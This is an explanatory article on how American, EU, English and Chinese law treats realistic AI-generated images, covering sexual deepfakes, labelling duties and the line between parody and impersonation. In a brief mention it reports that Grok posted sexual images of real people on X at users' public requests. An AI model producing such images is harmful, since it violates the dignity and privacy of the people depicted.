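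Guo and colleagues recommend something similar for platforms. Human fact-checkers can't examine every AI image, so software could send them the realistic ones that seem to provide strong evidence for the accompanying text. An invented example shows why this might work. A platform receives 10,000 AI images, of which 2,000 are photorealistic and 8,000 are stylised. Of these, 100 of the photorealistic images and 20 of the stylised ones are seriously misleading. Reviewing only the photorealistic images finds 100 of the 120 misleading ones, or 83%, while checking a fifth of the total. Banning photorealistic images would stop the same 100 but also block 1,900 harmless ones, so realism can justify a closer look at an image without justifying a ban.

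The argument from timing also weakens once someone posts the image, because the platform can then read the caption and see who posted it. In Guo and colleagues' experiment, an image's apparent support for its headline predicted belief almost as well as its realism did (0.29 points of belief per point on the scale, compared with 0.36). A platform that used realism alone at this stage would ignore information it already had.

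A chatbot can refuse to make sexual images of real people without considering how realistic the images would be. When a user uploads a photograph of a woman and asks the chatbot to undress her, the likeness and the sexual purpose are both clear from the request, whether the user wants a photograph or a cartoon. Realism is a more useful warning sign in cases like the Arup fraud, where the request might describe only several office workers in a video meeting.

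## Which laws apply only to fakes that look real?

The main American law against sexual deepfakes covers only images that could pass as genuine, although much of the harm they do doesn't depend on fooling anyone. Under the European Union's labelling rule, photorealism is a factor but isn't decisive. Whether other laws apply depends on whose likeness someone used, or on whether AI made the content.

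### The "digital forgery" test

Between 2019 and 2021, a New York man named Patrick Carey put former classmates' faces onto pornographic videos and posted them with the women's names, addresses and phone numbers. Mohlin (2025) recounts in *Synthetic Images, Authentic Harms* that New York had no law against such fakes of adults. Prosecutors could charge Carey under child abuse imagery laws only because they found one video of an underage victim.

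U.S. Congress' *TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025) made it a federal crime to publish a "digital forgery" online in certain circumstances. A digital forgery is an intimate image that meets three conditions:

- It shows an identifiable person.
- Someone made it with AI, software or other technology, which includes altering a real picture.
- A reasonable person viewing it as a whole would find it "indistinguishable from an authentic visual depiction of the individual".

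An image meets the test only if it shows a real person's likeness and looks realistic, so a photorealistic nude of an invented woman does not meet it, and neither does a cartoon of a real woman.

If the image shows an adult, prosecutors must also prove that she didn't consent to its publication, that she hadn't voluntarily exposed what it shows in a public or commercial setting, and that it isn't a matter of public concern. They must show that the publisher meant to harm her or did harm her, including psychologically. The maximum sentence is two years in prison, or three if the image shows a minor. The Act doesn't criminalise making a forgery and keeping it private.

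Suppose a man posts three AI-generated nudes of his ex-wife on a public forum to humiliate her. The first looks like a photograph taken in a bedroom. The second looks like an oil painting, but her face is clearly recognisable. The third is the same as the first, with "AI-generated" printed along the bottom.

The unlabelled photograph is a digital forgery. Miers points out in *A Takedown of the Take It Down Act* that the definition doesn't depend on whether any viewer believed the image, so it wouldn't help the man if everyone on the forum knew that he made fakes. A picture with a visible flaw, such as a malformed hand, is a less certain case. Congress didn't specify how long the reasonable person looks or whether she suspects AI, and both affect what people notice. The phrase "as a whole" suggests that one bad hand shouldn't protect the publisher, but a defence lawyer could insist on the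 literal meaning of "indistinguishable".

The painting is almost certainly not a digital forgery, because a reasonable person would see that it isn't a photograph. A prosecutor could argue that it is indistinguishable from a real painting of the woman, and that a real painting is also an authentic depiction. But this reading is strained, and courts may resolve ambiguity in criminal statutes in the defendant's favour. The Congressional Research Service's *The TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025) mentions this principle, the rule of lenity, when discussing "publish", another term that Congress left undefined.

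The labelled photograph is the disputed case. The man's lawyer would argue that the label is part of the image, so anyone who views the whole image can tell it from a real photograph by reading the line at the bottom. The prosecutor would reply that the test compares two depictions of the woman, and a line of text doesn't change how the image depicts her. The Act has no provision on labels, so its wording permits both arguments.

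The lawyer's argument is strongest for a large mark across the picture and weaker for a caption underneath or a disclaimer in the forum's rules, since neither of those is part of the image. If the argument succeeds, the man could publish the labelled picture without committing this offence, but other people could crop off the label within seconds. Someone who reposted the cropped version could then be guilty even though the man who made the picture was not.

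### The takedown rule may cover more, or less

Since May 19, 2026, the Act has also required platforms that host users' content to remove an intimate image within 48 hours of a valid request from the person shown. This part uses the term "intimate visual depiction", not "digital forgery", and the Congressional Research Service describes two ways courts could interpret the difference.

The narrow reading is that Congress used two terms, "intimate visual depiction" and "digital forgery", for two kinds of image, so platforms might not have to remove deepfakes at all. The broad reading is that a digital forgery is one kind of intimate visual depiction, so platforms must remove deepfakes too.

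Under the broad reading, the woman might be able to make the forum remove the painting even though posting it wasn't a crime under the Act, because the realism test appears only in the definition of a digital forgery. For someone who mainly wants the pictures gone, this could matter more than the criminal test. Platforms have little reason to resist, because the Act protects them from liability for removing material in good faith.

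### Labels and the DEFIANCE Act

Tech Policy Press' *US States Struggle to Define Deepfakes and Related Terms* warns that California's and Minnesota's tests, based on whether a deepfake could fool a reasonable person, may exclude sexual images that are crude or clearly labelled as fake. Texas originally banned only videos made "with the intent to deceive", so anyone who announced that a video was fake had an obvious defence. The state has since rewritten its definition.

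According to Mohlin, Indiana and North Carolina define synthetic intimate images by the technology used to make them. These definitions have no realism test, so as written they could also cover the oil painting. Mohlin would define the offence by what the image depicts and the harm it causes, and would not allow a disclaimer as a defence.

U.S. Congress' *DEFIANCE Act of 2025* (2025), a bill that would let victims sue, uses a realism test with almost the same "indistinguishable" wording as the TAKE IT DOWN Act. It adds that an image counts as a forgery even if a label, accompanying information or the setting shows that it is fake. A court would therefore have to judge the image as if the label weren't there.

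| Image of the ex-wife | Digital forgery under the TAKE IT DOWN Act? | Forgery under the DEFIANCE Act? |
|---|---|---|
| Looks like a photograph | Yes | Yes |
| Looks like an oil painting | Almost certainly not | Almost certainly not |
| Looks like a photograph, with an AI label | Disputed | Yes |

The rule on context would matter for images like those Grok posted on X, where the user's public request made it obvious that the picture was fake. Besides suing over publication, a victim could sue someone for making a forgery that the maker knew was likely to harm her, or for requesting and receiving one. She could claim $150,000 without proving the size of her loss, or $250,000 if the forgery was connected to sexual assault, stalking or harassment.

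The bill's findings state that labels do not reduce the harm to victims. That is probably too strong, since a label can at least stop some viewers from believing the woman posed for the picture.

If a known fake does such serious harm, it isn't obvious why the bill lets the woman sue over a labelled photograph but not over a recognisable painting, and the findings don't explain the choice. One possible reason is that the photograph is more vivid and humiliating. Another is that courts are more likely to uphold a narrow restriction on speech.

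The DEFIANCE Act is not yet law. Bloomberg Government's *US Senate Targets Sexual Deepfakes Amid Furor Over Grok Images* (2026) reports that the Senate passed it unanimously on January 13. It then stalled in the House, and on November 17 supporters were still asking for a vote, according to CBS News' *Paris Hilton returns to Capitol to push for House vote* (2026). Fight for the Future's *Pass the DEFIANCE Act!* warns that supporters will have to start again if the House doesn't vote before Congress adjourns.

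Until then, victims of deepfakes may not be able to sue under federal law. Congress gave people a right to sue over intimate images in 2022, but the National Association of Attorneys General considers it unsettled whether that right covers digital forgeries. Some states, including New York, let victims sue over such forgeries.

### Where "indistinguishable" came from

American law on child abuse imagery used the word "indistinguishable" long before the TAKE IT DOWN Act. In 1996 Congress banned sexual images that appeared to show a minor, even those made without a real child. The Supreme Court struck down that ban in *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition* (2002). It had earlier allowed bans on child abuse imagery because producing it harms real children, and it held that this reasoning didn't extend to images made without them. It also objected that the ban's wording could cover a Renaissance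 painting of a scene from mythology.

The government had argued that realistic computer images would make it hard to prove that a picture showed a real child. The Court didn't accept this as a reason to ban lawful images along with unlawful ones. Congress responded in the PROTECT Act of 2003 with a narrower rule covering computer images "indistinguishable" from images of a real minor. The Act defines an image as indistinguishable if an ordinary person would conclude that it showed an actual minor, and the definition excludes drawings, cartoons, sculptures and paintings.

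A defendant can still escape conviction under this rule by proving that nobody used an actual minor to make the image. An image's realism therefore shifts the burden of proof on that point to the defendant.

This realism test matters mostly for invented children. A separate provision covers images altered or created so that an identifiable child appears to be engaged in sexual conduct, and it doesn't use the word "indistinguishable". The Supreme Court left that provision in place in 2002 and observed that such images affect the interests of real children. Another provision covers obscene images of minors in any style, including drawings, whether or not the child exists. Miers therefore overgeneralizes in suggesting that child abuse imagery law covers synthetic images only when they are indistinguishable from real ones.

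This history makes the TAKE IT DOWN Act's realism test look like an awkward fit. The 2003 law uses realism to address a problem of evidence, since nobody may know whether the child in the picture exists. But the woman in a sexual deepfake does exist, and she can say that she never posed for it. Requiring realism protects jokes and drawings from prosecution, but it does little to identify which images hurt her. Miers notes that the newer test depends on whether an image resembles a particular real person, while the older one depends on whether it looks like a real child in general.

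England treats drawn images as a separate offence. The Protection of Children Act 1978 covers indecent photographs of children and "pseudo-photographs", images that appear to be photographs. The maximum sentence for making or distributing them is ten years. The Coroners and Justice Act 2009 made it an offence to possess a non-photographic "prohibited image" of a child, even an imaginary one. The image must be pornographic, show certain content, and be grossly offensive, disgusting or otherwise obscene. The maximum sentence for possession is three years.

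English law comes close to a sliding scale based on realism. It punishes photorealistic images more severely than drawn ones and under a simpler test, but a person can still be prosecuted for drawn images.

### The EU's definition of a deep fake

The EU's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, requires businesses and other professional users to disclose that a deep fake is artificial. The Act defines a deep fake as AI-made or AI-altered image, audio or video content that resembles existing subjects and "would falsely appear to a person to be authentic or truthful". On July 20, 2026, the Commission approved the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), which break this definition into four criteria:

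- **Resemblance:** The content must be highly similar to its subject, though not identical.
- **Existing:** The subject must exist, or be something that plausibly could exist or could have existed.
- **Type of subject:** The subject can be a person, object, place, event or "entity", a term that covers animals and other living things.
- **False appearance:** The content must be capable of misleading someone about whether it is authentic or truthful.

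The second criterion stretches the ordinary meaning of "existing". The Commission says a realistic video of an invented doctor can be a deep fake, because such a doctor could exist. This makes sense if the aim is to prevent deception, since an invented doctor can recommend a useless pill as convincingly as a real doctor can. But the first criterion requires an objective comparison between the content and its subject, and an invented doctor doesn't exist to be compared with the video. A company could reasonably argue that the Act covers only likenesses of real subjects. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the question.

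Of the four meanings of "realistic", the American test combines photorealism and likeness. The Commission's version relies more on plausibility and capacity to deceive, and can apply without the likeness of any particular person.

#### Why photorealism doesn't settle it

According to the guidelines, a high degree of photorealism makes it more likely that an image or video is a deep fake, but photorealism alone is "not determinative". The person using the AI system must also consider the content's message, where it will appear, and what the audience will expect. It doesn't matter whether that person intends to deceive anyone.

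The Commission's examples show how this works. The table pairs some that count as deep fakes with similar ones that don't.

| Deep fake | Not a deep fake |
|---|---|
| Two real footballers in an altered scene outside what looks like a stadium | A sphinx flying over the Eiffel Tower |
| A celebrity influencer in an AI-generated advertisement | Mice arguing about cheese in an AI-generated advertisement |
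| A film actor whom AI has made look younger | Real actors in front of an AI-generated prairie |
| An advertised product that AI has made look better than it is | A real car against an AI background, if the advertisement doesn't mislead people about the car |
| Cloned voices of a podcast's regular presenters discussing the news | An AI voice for a fictional character, if nobody is deceived about the narrator |

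The prairie may look as real as the younger actor, but film audiences expect artificial scenery. A video in which a realistic AI avatar of a chief executive congratulates employees also counts as a deep fake, even though the message is harmless. The EU definition covers content that could mislead people about its origin, including plenty that does little damage.

The Commission's examples of content that isn't a deep fake also include an AI cartoon based on an existing picture of a historical event. So the newspaper cartoon of the senator in handcuffs probably wouldn't need a visible label under this rule, while the fake news photograph would if a professional published it. The guidelines describe a lighter duty for deep fakes that are evidently satirical, but it still requires some disclosure.

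Small edits usually don't turn a real photograph into a deep fake. Examples in the guidelines include colour correction, noise reduction and removing a passer-by. But this depends on context. Replacing the background of a handbag advertisement may be trivial, while substantially changing the background of a news photograph could mislead readers about what happened.

#### Whom must it be able to fool?

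American juries have to imagine a reasonable person, but for deep fakes the Commission considers the people who can reasonably be expected to see the content, not a hypothetical average person. If that audience is likely to include children, older people or others with little experience of AI, content that would fool them may count as a deep fake.

Suppose a company posts a stiff, slightly blurry AI video of a minister promising every pensioner a cash payment. Most adults might recognise it as fake, but it could still be a deep fake under the guidelines if the company's page has many older followers who might believe it. The company doesn't have to anticipate every repost, though. If it shows a video only to subscribers or in a staff newsletter, it can generally consider only whether that audience would believe it.

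This approach fits the evidence on detection better than a single standard does, because how well people spot fakes depends on who is looking, what they are looking at and how long they look. But it is harder to apply, since only the person publishing the content may know who will see it. The EU sensibly places the duty to label on that person.

The definition could be circular, as could some American disclosure rules. If a prominent label means that nobody could take the content for real, the content arguably stops being a deep fake, and the law no longer requires the label. A New York rule quoted by the New York State Bar Association has the same problem because it requires disclosure for media "indistinguishable from reality to a reasonable person". The sensible solution is to judge the content before adding the label, much as the DEFIANCE Act would.

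#### Who has to label or mark content now?

The visible labelling duty has applied since August 2, 2026. According to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*, publishers don't have to label deep fakes made before then. Since the same date, companies that supply AI systems have also had to build in machine-readable marking for synthetic images, audio, video and text. Systems already on the market had until December 2 to add the marking, so both duties now apply to old and new systems. The Act has separate rules on telling people when they are dealing with an AI system and on labelling some published text.

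The marking duty applies whether or not the output looks real, so a supplier must mark an AI cartoon as well as a fake photograph, with exceptions for standard editing and some industrial uses. The EU requires this hidden mark on most AI content but a visible label only on deep fakes. The hidden mark doesn't satisfy the labelling duty, because viewers must be able to notice the disclosure without special tools. Breaking either rule can lead to a fine of up to €15 million or, for a company, 3% of its worldwide annual turnover if that is higher.

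A large exemption lets people who make deep fakes in a purely personal capacity leave them unlabelled, even if they post them on social media. If such posts are a regular source of income, the activity counts as professional, so an influencer who earns money from a fake arrest photograph would have to label it. An anonymous troll who earns nothing from the account would not, though other laws, such as those on defamation or data protection, could still apply.

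Platforms that only host other people's content have no labelling duty under this part of the Act either, though the Commission encourages them to preserve existing marks and labels. The hidden mark may be the only warning the law requires on the troll's picture, and it helps viewers only if it remains intact and the platform detects it.

### Laws based on likeness or AI origin

Liability can instead depend on whether the person shown gave permission. Rothman (2026), in *Reframing Deepfakes*, cites Tennessee's ELVIS Act of 2024, which makes people liable for circulating unauthorised digital replicas even if the replicas don't deceive the public. In December 2025, New York amended its law on digital replicas of dead people so that it no longer applies only to replicas likely to deceive.

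Denmark's government proposed a similar right in 2025, in an amendment to the country's copyright law. Anyone publishing a realistic digital imitation of a person's face, body or voice would need that person's consent or, for 50 years after the person's death, permission from whoever holds the rights. Labelling the imitation would not remove the need for consent. The proposal includes exceptions for parody and satire, and any final law may differ. It covers only "realistic" imitations, so a cartoon would probably fall outside it even if the person were recognisable.

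Consent doesn't prevent deception. An actor might license an AI double to praise a skin cream the actor has never tried, and viewers could still take the video for a sincere recommendation. Rothman thinks lawmakers should consider both whether the person authorised a deepfake and whether it deceives the public, and criticises recent American laws for giving too little attention to deception. The EU's labelling rule addresses deception but not consent, so a company can comply by labelling a deepfake of someone who never agreed to appear in it, although other laws may forbid the use.

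China's labelling rules, which took effect in September 2025, depend least on realism. Providers must add a label to the metadata of files containing AI-generated text, images, audio, video or virtual scenes, whether or not the content looks real. They must also add a visible or audible label when certain services, such as face swapping and voice synthesis, could confuse the public, so the potential for deception still matters for those labels. But platforms must check the metadata of uploaded files and display the same notice on any content it identifies as AI-generated, whether that is a cartoon of a senator in handcuffs or a fake photograph of the arrest.

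## How does the law separate parody from impersonation?

A parody has to resemble its target, or the audience won't know whom the joke is about. Safeguards that tighten as imitations become more convincing would therefore restrict the most skilful parodists most. Courts have mostly separated parody from impersonation by looking at what an audience could believe and what the imitator was trying to gain.

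In a brief to the U.S. Supreme Court in October 2022, the satirical newspaper The Onion argued that parodists imitate a serious form so that readers briefly take them seriously, and that the joke works when readers realise their mistake. A warning at the top would spoil that moment. The brief was partly a parody itself, and claimed that The Onion had 4.3 trillion daily readers.

The Onion was supporting Anthony Novak, who in 2016 made a Facebook page that copied the name and profile picture of the Parma, Ohio, police department's page. His posts included a recruitment notice discouraging minorities from applying and an offer of free abortions in a police van. When the department warned people about the fake page, Novak copied the warning onto it. He also deleted comments that pointed out the page was fake. Police arrested him under a state law against using a computer to disrupt police work.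 He spent four days in jail, and a jury later acquitted him.

Novak sued and lost. In 2022 a federal appeals court held that the officers had qualified immunity, which protects officials unless they violate a clearly established right. The court reasoned that even if the page was protected parody, the officers could reasonably have believed that copying the warning and deleting the comments were not protected. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in February 2023, so *Novak v. City of Parma* did not resolve how closely a parodist may copy an official page.

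Novak's page looked almost exactly like the real one, but its posts were absurd. He hurt his case in court by removing clues that would have helped confused readers, which has little to do with how realistic the page looked.

### Could a reasonable person take it as fact?

In 1983 *Hustler* magazine printed a fake advertisement for the drink Campari. The real advertisements featured celebrities talking about their "first time" drinking it. In the fake one, the evangelist Jerry Falwell described his first sexual experience as a drunken encounter with his mother in an outhouse. The magazine told readers in small print at the bottom not to take it seriously.

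Jerry Falwell sued *Hustler* over a parody advertisement about him. The jury rejected his libel claim because it found that nobody could reasonably understand the advertisement as describing actual facts about him, but it awarded him $200,000 for emotional distress. In *Hustler Magazine v. Falwell* (1988), the Supreme Court unanimously overturned the award. It held that public figures cannot recover damages for emotional distress caused by a publication unless the publication contains a false statement of fact and the publisher knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was true.

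The advertisement carried a real photograph of Falwell, so a rule based on photorealism or likeness would have counted against *Hustler*. The magazine won because the story was unbelievable. If believability is the test, a flawless AI video of a senator wrestling a dragon is safe, while a crude one of the senator taking an envelope of cash might not be.

When Novak's case first reached the appeals court, in 2019, the judges wrote that parody should be judged by how a reasonable reader would take it, not the "most gullible person on Facebook". A few confused callers to the police station therefore didn't make his page a lie. But this standard was easier to apply when a reasonable person could usually see that a video was an imitation. With a good AI video, that person has to rely on the words, the plausibility of the event and where the video appears.

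### Would customers be confused about who made it?

Trademark law protects a different interest, so a court needs to decide only whether customers were likely to be mistaken about who made or approved a product, not whether anyone believed a joke.

*Jack Daniel's Properties v. VIP Products* (2023) concerned VIP's Bad Spaniels, a squeaky dog toy shaped like a bottle of Jack Daniel's whiskey. The toy replaced "Old No. 7" on the label with "The Old No. 2 On Your Tennessee Carpet". A lower court had given VIP the extra protection that American courts often give to artistic works that use a trademark. The Supreme Court ruled that this protection doesn't apply when a company uses the mark as a brand for its own goods, as VIP did. Courts must then ask the ordinary question of whether consumers are likely to be confused. A successful parody still helps the defendant, because someone who gets the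 joke is unlikely to think that the distillery made the toy.

When the case went back to the trial court, VIP won on confusion but lost overall because the judge found, in January 2025, that the toy tarnished the whiskey's reputation by associating it with dog excrement. As with some sexual deepfakes, the law recognised a harm that didn't depend on fooling anybody.

An AI satirist who puts a news channel's logo in the corner of a fake broadcast is commenting on the channel or using it as scenery. If the satirist instead brands a comedy channel with an altered version of the logo, courts will treat the case more like Bad Spaniels. The similarity of the logo matters in both cases, but the photorealism of the rest of the screen hardly does.

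### When does imitation become impersonation?

Impersonation laws usually require a false claim of identity and a harmful purpose. Under California's online impersonation law, a prosecutor must prove that someone knowingly and credibly impersonated a real person without consent, in order to harm, intimidate, threaten or defraud. An impersonation is credible if another person reasonably believed it or would have. Realism therefore helps prove one element of the crime, but a perfect imitation without such a purpose is legal under this statute. The word "harm" is the weak point, because a satirist may well want to damage a politician's reputation.

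During a feud over the Dead Sea Scrolls, Raphael Golb opened an email account in the name of Lawrence Schiffman, a professor at New York University, and wrote to Schiffman's colleagues and students as if the professor were admitting to plagiarism. Golb called the emails satire, but some of his New York convictions for criminal impersonation survived his appeals. The emails were plain text, with no imitation of Schiffman's face or voice, and they worked because the recipients thought they were from him. A cartoonist who drew Schiffman confessing to plagiarism and signed the drawing with their own name would have been in a much stronger legal position.

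The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main American consumer protection agency, has a narrower rule. Since April 2024, the rule has made it illegal to "materially and falsely pose as" a government body or business in commerce, or to misrepresent a connection with one. A falsehood is material if it is likely to affect what consumers do, such as whether they pay a bill. A fake tax office that collects payments clearly breaks the rule, but a comedy sketch about the tax office doesn't, because nobody pays anything as a result. The FTC can act without proving that the impersonator meant to deceive, but to collect civil penalties it must show that the impersonator knew, or should have known, that the conduct was unlawful.

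The rule as adopted doesn't cover the impersonation of private individuals. In February 2024 the FTC proposed adding them and making companies liable for supplying tools or services that they had reason to know would be used for illegal impersonation. Under the second proposal, an AI developer's liability would depend on what it had reason to know about a customer's purpose, however realistic its output was.

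### The Kamala Harris video and California's law

On July 26, 2024, Christopher Kohls, who posts political videos as "Mr Reagan", published a fake campaign advertisement for Kamala Harris. According to *Kohls v. Bonta* (2024), a page by the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute, which represents him, an AI copy of her voice narrated the video and called her "the ultimate diversity hire". Kohls labelled the video as parody. Elon Musk then shared it without mentioning that it was parody, and California's governor, Gavin Newsom, denounced it. On September 17, Newsom signed two laws on election deepfakes, and Kohls sued within minutes.

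California's AB 2839 banned certain election content if it "would falsely appear to a reasonable person to be an authentic record". It covered images, audio and video of candidates doing or saying things they hadn't, if this was reasonably likely to harm their reputation or their chances of winning. It also covered fakes of election officials and voting equipment that could undermine confidence in the result. Anyone who received such content could sue, even over a repost.

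Satirists could use a safe harbour only if they stated that the content "has been manipulated for purposes of satire or parody". In a video, the statement had to stay on screen throughout, in letters at least as large as any other text. If a widescreen parody opened with "HARRIS 2024" filling the width of the screen, the disclaimer would need about seven lines at that size, and only about three would fit. Kohls could comply only by shrinking his titles, which would make the video look less like the advertisements he was mocking.

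In *Kohls v. Bonta* (2025), the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California ruled for Kohls and two other plaintiffs, the satirical site The Babylon Bee and the commentator Kelly Chang Rickert. Judge John Mendez accepted that California had a compelling interest in protecting elections from deepfakes. He cited the robocalls in a fake Joe Biden voice that told New Hampshire voters to stay away from the polls in 2024. But a law that restricts political speech because of its content must use the least restrictive means available, and Mendez found several problems with this one:

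- It punished fakes that could hurt a candidate but not fakes that could help. A false clip of a candidate rescuing a child was legal, while one of the same candidate pushing a child over might not be.
- It reached content that was only "reasonably likely" to do harm. Defamation and fraud usually require actual harm.
- It let almost anyone sue, where defamation law limits the right to the people who were harmed.
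- Its standard was too vague. A fake clip of a candidate calling for open borders might please some voters and repel others, so nobody could say in advance whether it would hurt the campaign.

California argued that the law didn't cover parody, because parody doesn't purport to be an authentic record. That was hard to reconcile with the state's earlier statement that a voter could have thought the Harris video was real, and at the hearing the state's lawyer wouldn't say whether the law covered the video. Mendez found that ordinary people had mistaken the plaintiffs' videos for genuine ones.

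Removing the size requirement would not have saved the safe harbour. Mendez wrote that a compulsory disclaimer on parody "would kill the joke", and that a label rule for satire alone would not cover fakes meant purely to deceive, which are more harmful. He suggested narrower laws, such as ones against false information about when and where to vote, or against speech that actually intimidates voters. His order protects only the plaintiffs from enforcement of AB 2839.

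The other law, AB 2655, required large platforms to block or remove deceptive election content. MediaPost's *Musk, Rumble And Others Battle California AG Over Deep Fake Law* reports that Mendez rejected it on different grounds, holding that it conflicted with Section 230, the federal law that protects platforms from liability for what their users post. California has appealed.

### The same video in Minnesota

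Minnesota's law led to a different answer on whether Kohls's video was a deepfake. Since 2023, Minnesota has made it a crime to share a deepfake of someone without their consent shortly before an election, with intent to injure a candidate or influence the result. The law covers only material "so realistic that a reasonable person would believe" it shows real speech or conduct, and has no separate exception for parody. Since 2024, a candidate who breaks it can also lose a nomination or an elected office.

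Kohls and Mary Franson, a state legislator who had reshared Musk's post, challenged the law. On February 9, 2026, a federal appeals court ruled on whether they could sue. Chief Judge Colloton (2026), in *Kohls v. Ellison*, wrote that Kohls's labelled parodies were not deepfakes under the statute, because viewers would know from the label not to take them as stating actual facts. Kohls therefore had nothing to fear from the law and no standing to challenge it. Franson did have standing, because she had posted the same video without the label and a reasonable person could have thought it was real.

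Minnesota's lawyers had argued that no reasonable person would believe the video even without a label, but their own expert testified that users often can't tell whether deepfakes are real. The court also noted evidence that a sitting governor and senator thought the video was realistic.

So the same video, with the same cloned voice, was lawful on one account and possibly criminal on another. It was realistic enough for the law to apply, but the label on Kohls's post exempted that copy.

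The court refused to block Minnesota's law while the case continues, because Franson had waited more than 16 months to ask, after voting for the law herself. It didn't decide whether the law is constitutional. Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute's *Kohls v. Ellison* (2024, since updated) reports that the court denied a rehearing and that the case is on hold for possible coordination with a suit by Musk's company X. FindLaw reports that a judge had already dismissed part of X's suit in December 2025. Minnesota has asked the court to dismiss X's amended complaint, according to Law360's *Minn. AG Says X Lacks Standing To Challenge Deepfake Law*.

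Two other states' laws fared worse in court in 2026. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Hawaii Deceptive Election-Related Deepfake Disclaimer Requirement Struck Down* (2026) describes a January ruling for The Babylon Bee. Hawaii had made it illegal to distribute deceptive election media in reckless disregard of the risk to a candidate. Like California, it exempted media that carried a disclaimer as large as the largest text, but anyone who altered existing footage also had to cite the original. The judge found the law unconstitutional because Hawaii hadn't shown that education, fact-checking or its existing laws would be inadequate. MediaPost's *Montana Deepfake Law Likely Unconstitutional, Judge Rules* (2026) reports that in September a federal judge found that a Montana law requiring disclaimers on negative political advertisements with AI content was probably unconstitutional too.

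### Satire under European law

The EU's Court of Justice defined parody in *Deckmyn v Vandersteen* (2014), a copyright case. The rights holders of the comic *Suske en Wiske* sued after Johan Deckmyn, a Flemish nationalist politician, handed out calendars whose cover imitated one of the old comic books. In the original drawing, a benefactor scattered coins to a crowd. Deckmyn's version replaced him with the mayor of Ghent and showed veiled women and people of colour picking up the money.

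The Court held that a parody must evoke an existing work while being noticeably different from it, and must express humour or mockery. It doesn't have to criticise the work it borrows from, name its source, or make clear that someone other than the original author created it. National courts must still balance freedom of expression against the rights holders' interests, which can include not having their work associated with a discriminatory message.

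A parody can be "noticeably different" from the original because of what happens in it, even if it looks just as realistic. A fake news report in which the presenter interviews a goose could meet this test while matching the broadcaster's lighting, graphics and presenter exactly. Deckmyn's definition concerns only copyright in the work, so it doesn't settle whether the presenter can object to the use of her face.

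The AI Act deals with deception separately, through its labelling duty for deep fakes. If a deep fake is part of an "evidently" artistic, creative, satirical or fictional work, professional users may disclose it in a way that doesn't hamper people's enjoyment. The European Commission's guidelines tell them to consider:

- whether the content uses a recognisable satirical or artistic style, such as irony or exaggeration;
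- whether it appears somewhere that people associate with satire, art or fiction;
- what the audience expects.

The Commission reads "evidently" strictly. The full labelling duty applies if viewers might be unsure whether something is satire, or if a work is informative as well as creative. An altered picture that puts a real politician in a scene clearly meant to mock a policy qualifies for the lighter duty. Images suggesting that celebrities did things they never did don't qualify if they have no satirical or fictional purpose. Realistic AI scenes of the Holocaust on public social media don't qualify either.

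Satirists also have to respect other people's rights, such as data protection and copyright. Even the lighter disclosure must be clear and reach viewers no later than their first exposure to the content. A notice that appears only after the punchline would probably come too late, so EU law still spoils some of the surprise that The Onion wanted to protect, though a small icon spoils much less of it than a sentence that fills the screen.

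In June 2026 the European Commission published its *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* to help companies comply. Signing is voluntary, and the code offers an optional EU icon in three variants. Munch (2026), in *European Commission publishes Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, explains that signatories agree to place icons or labels where people will notice them immediately, and to embed them in the content unless the platform's interface can display them. For evident satire, they agree to use a form of disclosure that preserves the quality of the work. The code leaves much to the satirist's judgement, which is probably unavoidable because a label that suits a ten-minute film could ruin a six-second joke.

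### One clip in two places

Suppose a satirist makes a photorealistic video of a real senator who voted against flood relief. In the video, the senator stands in a flooded street and offers residents a discount on swimming lessons. A television station's logo appears in the corner of the screen. The satirist posts the video on a popular page that has "satire" in its name and earns money from advertisements. The video itself has no label. A week before the election, another user who knows it is a joke downloads it and posts it with the caption "He really said this."

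The table applies each rule as written, leaving aside the rulings against California's law. It applies the European rules as if the same thing had happened in the EU.

| Rule | On the satirist's page | In the repost |
|---|---|---|
| Stating actual facts (*Hustler*) | Protected, since the joke is clear | Viewers could take it as fact |
| Confusion about source (*Jack Daniel's*) | Unlikely, since the logo isn't the page's brand | More possible, but the user isn't selling anything |
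| California's impersonation law | No, since the satirist isn't posing as the senator | No, for the same reason |
| FTC rule | No | No |
| California's AB 2839 | Probably covered without the required disclaimer | Probably covered |
| Minnesota's election law | Probably not covered | Arguably covered |
| *Deckmyn* definition of parody | Met, if the clip imitates a real broadcast | Still met |
| EU labelling duty | A discreet label at most | No duty for the reposting user |

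The clip is equally realistic in both places, so realism can't explain why some of the answers change. Realism still matters, because nobody in either place would have believed a cartoon senator. But once a clip is realistic enough to be believed, whether it would fool a reasonable person depends on the setting and the caption.

A user who reposted the clip honestly believing it was real wouldn't be liable to the senator for defamation, because public figures must prove that the speaker knew a statement was false or was reckless about whether it was true. Section 230 also protects users, not just platforms, when they pass on other people's content. It doesn't protect what they add, so the user who wrote "He really said this" could be liable for that statement.

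Whether the impersonation rules apply depends on intent. If the satirist opened an account in the senator's name and used the clip to collect donations, the satirist would be committing fraud, even though the video would look the same. If the swimming lessons came with a payment link and a false claim that a federal agency was running them, the FTC rule could apply as well.

The EU result is the oddest because the labelling duty is weakest where the clip is most deceptive. The satirist may have to add a label for followers who already know the clip is a joke, though it may not even count as a deep fake there if they are unlikely enough to take it as authentic. The satirist might have to consider a wider audience if the page is public and its clips often spread. The user who strips out the context has no labelling duty under the AI Act because, like a platform, that user only passes on AI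 content that somebody else made.

### Should satirists have to label their work?

Opponents of compulsory labels have reason to worry about enforcement as well as spoiled jokes. Laws like Minnesota's depend on whether a video seems "realistic" to a "reasonable person", and Kohls and Franson's lawyers argue that such subjective terms invite selective enforcement, according to MediaPost's *Political Commentator, Lawmaker Press Challenge To Minnesota's 'Deep Fake' Ban*. The officials who decide whom to prosecute may belong to the party a satirist is mocking. A satirist with no legal budget might also label everything, or stop making political videos, to avoid an expensive case they would eventually win. Calvert (2026), in *Regulating Political Deepfakes*, welcomed the Hawaii ruling as a victory for satirical commentary over an overly broad law.

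Supporters of labels can point out that corrections often arrive late. Hawaii's expert testified that political deepfakes are highly realistic, "sticky" and quick to spread, so fact-checkers may not correct them in time for the vote. A label is there from the first viewing. It also restricts the satirist much less than a ban, and the Minnesota case shows that it can be a satirist's best legal protection. Experiments suggest that labels only partly reduce a deepfake's influence, but even that may be worth having in a close election.

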